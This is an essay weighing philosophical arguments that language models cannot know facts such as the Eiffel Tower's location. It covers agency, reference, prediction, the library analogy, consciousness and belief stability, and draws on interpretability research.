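Some critics think that no language model could know where Eiffel was born or where his tower is, even if it could use those facts to plan a tour. They object to the kind of thing a model is, so more correct answers won't persuade them. Numbering the premises makes their arguments easier to assess, because each argument usually depends on a single doubtful step.

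### Having something at stake

One dispute began with Yildirim and Paul's *From task structures to world models*, which credits language models with instrumental knowledge and contrasts this with the "worldly" knowledge that people ordinarily have. A person with worldly knowledge uses a world model, an inner representation that preserves the structure of the things it stands for, including what causes what.

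Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it correctly chose the ball on the box every time. When they wrote "sphere" and "cube" instead, it gave the wrong answer eight times out of ten. The change of words would hardly affect someone who pictured the objects. Yildirim and Paul suggest that GPT-4 may have compared how plausible the two phrases were, which works less well for rarer phrases.

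Yildirim and Paul think a model might still gain some worldly knowledge through compression. The weights are too few to hold all the training text, so training favours compact ways of reproducing it. For example, the distances between every pair of 200 landmarks are 19,900 numbers, but a model could calculate them all from the landmarks' 400 map coordinates. Yildirim and Paul concede that text can be compressed in many other ways, and that it takes "a leap of faith" to suppose that language models recover the structure of the world.

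Yildirim and Paul's best evidence that models can have worldly knowledge is Othello-GPT, a small network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the whole board from the network's activations, and when they edited the activations to change the board, its predictions changed to match. But the network had seen more than a million games played on 64 squares, and text covers the real world much more thinly. The evidence from ordinary language is weaker. One study that Yildirim and Paul cite found a correlation of only about 0.2 between a model's arrangement of colours and the way people perceive them. They expect models to have at most partial worldly knowledge in realistic settings.

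Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024), in *LLMs don't know anything*, reply that even this is too generous. A map doesn't know the way home, and an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic. These are tools, and the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use them. Their main argument is:

1. Only an agent can know anything.
2. A language model isn't an agent, because it performs people's tasks and none of its own.
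3. So a language model knows nothing.

Which premise is doubtful depends on what an agent is. According to Millière and Buckner, Patrick Butlin proposed in 2025 that a system is an agent if it can learn to choose outputs that help it achieve a goal over several steps. Many systems that combine a language model with tools and memory arguably meet this definition, so the second premise is probably false of them.

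Goddu and colleagues have a more demanding notion of agency in mind. They observe that maps have no destinations to reach and abacuses have no debts to pay, whereas people learn by making differences that they need and want to make as living, social beings. If only a living being with needs can be an agent, the premise that language models aren't agents is safe, but the premise that only agents can know things needs more support than the map and the abacus give it. Those tools lack much else besides needs. A map can't answer an unexpected question or correct someone's itinerary, so we can explain why it knows nothing without mentioning life. And a person who stopped wanting anything wouldn't, as a result, stop knowing where the Eiffel Tower is.

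Goddu and colleagues could answer that she learned it while she still had wants. That would make their claim one about how knowledge begins, and they have a separate argument about this:

1. Knowledge of the world rests on grasping what it is to make something happen.
2. No amount of prediction can provide that grasp.
3. A language model only learns to predict.
4. So a language model has no knowledge of the world.

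One argument compares a language model to someone who sees coloured lights on a wall, always green, then yellow, then red. She can predict the next colour without understanding that a traffic light outside produces the sequence, or what would change it. Proponents cite evidence from developmental psychology that children get their concept of cause from their own and other people's goal-directed actions.

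Goddu and colleagues are right that watching traffic lights isn't enough to learn what depends on what. But a language model predicts text, and people write about what happened when they changed something, for example that the colours disappeared when workmen covered the traffic light. A model that represented what depends on what could predict such reports better. People also learn what earthquakes and poisons do by reading about them, without having to cause an earthquake or use a poison. Goddu and colleagues could reply that readers already have the concept of causing something, from their own actions. That may be true, but evidence about how children acquire a concept doesn't show that it can't be acquired in another way.

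Research on the inside of networks bears on the second premise of this causal argument because it can show whether a model represents dependencies between things and uses them to answer. Othello-GPT provides only limited evidence of this. Millière and Buckner report that it seems to rely on a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules, and that there is no evidence that it plays out future moves before choosing one. Because researchers altered the board themselves, their experiment shows that the board representation affects the network's output, but not that the network understands causes. No discovery about a model's activations could confirm or refute the separate claim that only living beings can know things.

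### Whether a model's words are about Paris

Knowledge is factive, and only something with a meaning can be true. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that training on text alone can't teach a system what words mean. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islanders and learns to imitate one of them from the patterns in their messages. It manages small talk, but when the other islander asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, it can't help, because it has never connected those words with bears or sticks. Chatbots now give sensible advice about bears, so the story no longer predicts how such systems behave, but the argument about meaning doesn't depend on that prediction. Applied to the tower, it runs:

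1. To know that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, a system needs a thought or statement about Paris.
2. A system's words are about a thing only if the system has the right connection to that thing.
3. A system trained only on text has no such connection to Paris.
4. So it doesn't know that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

*Language writ large* (2025) connects this problem with truth. People's senses and movements let them connect words with things and combine words into true or false propositions. ChatGPT has none of this sensorimotor grounding.

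The third premise is the most doubtful. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a name refers to something through a chain of uses going back to its original naming, not because each speaker has met the thing or can describe it. Someone who has only overheard the name "Maurice Koechlin" and thinks he was a composer still has a false belief about Koechlin, the engineer who first sketched the Eiffel Tower. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this to language models. A model learns the word "Paris" from text by people who use it to refer to Paris, so the model's word can refer to Paris too, provided that the model counts as part of their linguistic community.

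Kripke required a speaker to intend to use the name as others had used it, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. Two papers from 2025 try to avoid this problem. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design takes the place of this intention, because developers build models to continue existing patterns of use. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement and holds that mechanical repetition can be enough. *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025) calls Koch's strategy needlessly controversial.

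Cappelen and Dever (2021) had already proposed a broader answer in *Making AI Intelligible*. They think that what an AI system's states mean depends on facts outside it, such as how it was trained, and that existing theories of this kind need to become less centred on human beings. In their example, an invented neural network called SmartCredit gives a mortgage applicant a score of 550. The bank can show her every calculation, but none of them explains what makes 550 a measure of creditworthiness. The network's training history is more informative, because developers trained it to match scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. With other data, the same program might have learned to assess political affiliation.

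These replies make it plausible that a model's sentence about the tower is true. They don't show that the model has a thought about Paris, because the word "Paris" in a guidebook also refers to the city, and a guidebook has no thoughts. Emma Borg accepted both points in 2025, arguing that a model's words can inherit their meaning from the linguistic community while the model lacks the "original intentionality" that conscious understanding requires.

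Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière (2025) ask what function a model's inner states have. They argue that next-word prediction may give those states only the function of tracking words. But when people rank a chatbot's answers partly for factual accuracy, training keeps the states that lead to accurate answers, and those states acquire the function of tracking the world. On this view, a model doesn't need a camera or a body to represent the world, and having one wouldn't be enough. However, as with the labels for truth probes, people can reward only what they believe is accurate, so the function of those states could be to track what raters believe.

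Inheritance also can't explain every name a model uses. Suppose a model draws the Eiffel Tower with keyboard characters and calls one row of dashes "the Gallery of Winds". Nobody had used that name before, so the model can't have inherited its reference. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. They suggest attributing beliefs and intentions to a model if that is the most tractable way to explain its behaviour. A model with beliefs and intentions could introduce a name much as a person does.

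Another reply is that a word's meaning comes from its role among other words and concepts. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill point out that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine exists, and text is full of evidence about such roles. This account works less well for "Paris". If a distant planet had a city with a tower, a river and a history exactly like those of Paris, its name would play the same role as "Paris", so the role alone doesn't determine which city a word refers to.

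Examining a network can help establish whether it has a state that works like a thought about Paris. It can't establish that the state is about Paris rather than the city on the other planet. On the externalist view, that depends on where the training text came from, and the weights would be the same either way.

### Likely next words

In 2022 the computer scientist Murray Shanahan warned against everyday talk of what language models know. His argument, applied to the tower, is:

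1. A language model learns only which words are likely to follow which.
2. Knowing that "Paris" is likely to follow "The Eiffel Tower is in" is different from knowing that the tower is in Paris.
3. So a language model doesn't know that the tower is in Paris.

The second premise is correct. "Sherlock Holmes lived at 221B" is usually followed by "Baker Street", though no such man lived there. The first premise is doubtful because of the word "only". Someone who assumes that a system trained to predict words learns nothing else commits the redescription fallacy.

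Research into a model's workings bears most directly on this argument, because what a network computes before it produces a word is an empirical question. The philosopher Nicholas Shea distinguishes computations that depend on particular contents from ones that apply the same procedure whatever the content. Completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" depends on the particular words. Inferring that Socrates is mortal, because he is a man and all men are mortal, can be done by a general procedure that works just as well for reasoning about towers.

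Millière and Buckner describe evidence that networks can learn general procedures. In a 2025 study, Yiwei Wu and colleagues trained a network on short programs in which one variable could take its value from another. The network first used shallow shortcuts but later learned to follow the chain of variables, whatever their names and values. Another 2025 study found that language models have a general circuit for syllogisms, but that information stored elsewhere in the model can override it. For instance, given "All towers are in Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower is a tower", a model might not draw the valid conclusion that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, because it has stored the information that the tower is in Paris.

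So the first premise is too strong as a claim about everything models learn. It could still be true of simple recall, if "Eiffel Tower" leads to "Paris" as directly as "Curiosity killed the" leads to "cat". But in the experiments on Claude, replacing "France" with "China" inside the model also changed the capital, language and continent it named. That is evidence against such a direct link for countries, and similar experiments could test for one with landmarks.

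Shanahan also stressed that a model by itself can't check its words against the world. A chatbot that searches the web can do this to some extent, but the results go into its prompt and don't change its weights.

### The library

A critic can grant that models learn more than word order and still hold that they only pass on what people knew. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, describe AI models as cultural technologies, which help people transmit what they have learned, and as powerful imitation engines. Lederman and Mahowald call their version of the idea "bibliotechnism". On their view, a model's output has meaning because it inherits meaning from the text that people wrote, much as the books in a library do. An argument against knowledge would add a further step:

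1. A language model only passes on what people have written.
2. Something that only passes on what people have written has no knowledge of its own.
3. So a language model has no knowledge of its own.

Lederman and Mahowald don't draw this conclusion, and in their answer to the novel reference problem they allow that models may have beliefs. The first premise is the one to test, using a fact that several documents together imply but none states.

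Suppose researchers invent two people, Ferrand and Picard, and write two documents about them. One document says which of them stored the Eiffel Tower's spare lamps in a workshop. The other says whose workshop was in Rouen and whose was in Reims. The researchers train four copies of a model, each on a different version of the documents, and ask each copy where the lamps were.

| Who stored the lamps | Ferrand's workshop | Picard's workshop | Right answer |
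|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrand | Rouen | Reims | Rouen |
| Picard | Rouen | Reims | Reims |
| Ferrand | Reims | Rouen | Reims |
| Picard | Reims | Rouen | Rouen |

Either document alone leaves the two cities equally likely, so a model that only repeated or imitated one document would be right about half the time over many such examples. A model that was nearly always right would have combined the documents, whereas readers of a library containing both would have to combine them themselves.

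Researchers trained Othello-GPT to predict moves from transcripts of Othello games. A transcript lists the squares where players put their discs, but it doesn't record the colour changes when a player traps a line of the opponent's discs. Yet researchers could read the colour of the disc on a given square from the network's activations, and when they changed it there, the network predicted different moves. This is good evidence that training on records can produce a system that works out something missing from them. It is weaker evidence about language models, since Othello has a few fixed rules and the world that people write about doesn't.

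The library comparison fits innovation better. Yiu and colleagues compared models with children on discovering new tools and causal structures, and concluded that machines may need more than large-scale language and image data to innovate as children do. They tested models from 2023 or earlier. Failing to innovate also differs from failing to know, since a person can know where the Eiffel Tower is without having discovered it.

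Most people who know that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris learned it from someone else, which casts doubt on the premise that facts taken from other people's writing don't count as knowledge. A schoolchild who has never visited Paris got both the fact and the word "Paris" from other people. We say that she knows where the tower is, and that the book she read doesn't, because of what she can do with the fact. If a model can do many of the same things, having learned from other people's writing isn't enough to show that it knows nothing.

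### Belief without consciousness

Philosophers who think that knowledge requires belief can attack it at that point:

1. Only a conscious being can believe anything.
2. Language models aren't conscious.
3. Whatever knows something believes it.
4. So language models know nothing.

The first premise requires a believer to be capable of conscious experience, but it doesn't require every belief to be conscious. People keep their beliefs while they sleep, and they can still wake up and have experiences. A defender of the premise has to explain why that capacity matters to a belief about the Eiffel Tower. If the belief guides a sleepwalker to the right Métro station without any experience on her part, it seems to affect her behavior as it would if she were awake.

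Chalmers avoids the premise rather than refuting it, since his generalised attitudes don't require a mind. He notes that engineers already speak of a system's models, goals and probabilities, terms that sound less mental than beliefs, desires and degrees of belief. His scheme also covers representations that don't resemble sentences, such as a mouse's map of its surroundings. A language model might represent the Eiffel Tower's location in that form, without an inner equivalent of the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris".

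The scheme has substance because it requires more than showing that a concept is active. For example, the concepts of the tower and of Paris could both be active when a model processes "The Eiffel Tower is not in Paris". A researcher must also find out which proposition the model represents and what attitude it has toward that proposition. The model might take the tower to be in Paris, have the goal of persuading someone that it is, or suppose that it is for the sake of argument. Interpretability research could in principle distinguish these attitudes by their effects on later answers.

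However, showing that a model has a generalised belief doesn't establish that it knows anything in the ordinary sense, since even a thermostat can have a generalised attitude to the temperature. Someone who accepts the first premise can agree with everything Chalmers says about models and still deny that they have beliefs.

Findings about a network's workings could bear on the second premise only when combined with a theory of consciousness. Evidence that many parts of Claude can share information is relevant if such sharing makes information conscious, but not if consciousness requires a living body. The evidence can't determine which theory is right.

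### Changing answers and changing characters

Another argument about belief relies on how easily a model's answers change. A model may say the tower's location is certain in one conversation and doubtful in the next, or say the tower is in Rome when a user asks the model to play a confused tourist.

1. A belief has to be fairly stable across different questions and situations.
2. A language model's answers change with the wording of the prompt and the character it is playing.
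3. So a language model has no beliefs.

Simon Goldstein and Ben Levinstein (2024) defend the view that models have inner states that represent things, but they find it debatable whether those states are beliefs, partly because of this instability. On their view, as Millière and Buckner explain, full beliefs must also combine with desires to produce action in a stable way. Their defence therefore supports the claim that models meet some of the requirements for belief, but leaves open whether they meet the rest.

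The argument isn't valid as it stands, because the first premise is about beliefs and the second is about answers. An actor playing a confused tourist can say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome while believing that it is in Paris. To support the conclusion, a critic has to show that the model's inner state is unstable, as well as its answers.

Measuring a model's confidence from its answers won't settle this. Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street argued in 2025 that all three usual methods are unreliable. When researchers ask a model how confident it is, randomness in how it generates text affects the reply. When they count how often it gives the same answer, the result depends on settings that the user controls. One such setting, called temperature, makes the choice of words more or less random. Suppose that a model can answer only "Paris" or "Lyon" and gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at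 temperature 1. At temperature $T$ it will choose "Paris" with probability:

$$\frac{0.8^{1/T}}{0.8^{1/T} + 0.2^{1/T}}$$

This is about 0.94 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.67 at a temperature of 2. The weights are the same in both cases, so the difference can't reflect a change in what the model has learned. The third method treats the probability of a word as the model's confidence in a proposition. But after "The Eiffel Tower is in", "France" is also correct, and any probability given to it lowers the probability of "Paris" without indicating any doubt about the city.

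Looking inside the model is more promising. Researchers could find an internal state that encodes the tower's location and affects ordinary answers, then prompt the model to play the tourist and check whether that state still encodes Paris when the model answers "Rome". If it does, and the model still relies on it elsewhere, for example when it steps out of character to warn the user about the mistake, the changed answer is only role-play. If the state now encodes Rome, and shifting it back to Paris restores the answer "Paris", playing the character has changed what the model represents.

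Existing results are mixed. Ying and colleagues' truth probes failed when a prompt told the model to play a dishonest person. The model's representation of truth may have changed with the character, or the probes may have relied on features of ordinary prompts. But the claims that Slocum and colleagues taught through documents mostly survived challenges.

Whether a model knows a fact may therefore depend on the fact. Few of the characters a user might assign would have reason to doubt that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so a model can give the same answer when playing nearly all of them. A single settled view is much harder to find in its answers about whether the tower is beautiful, because an admirer of Eiffel and a critic of ironwork would disagree.
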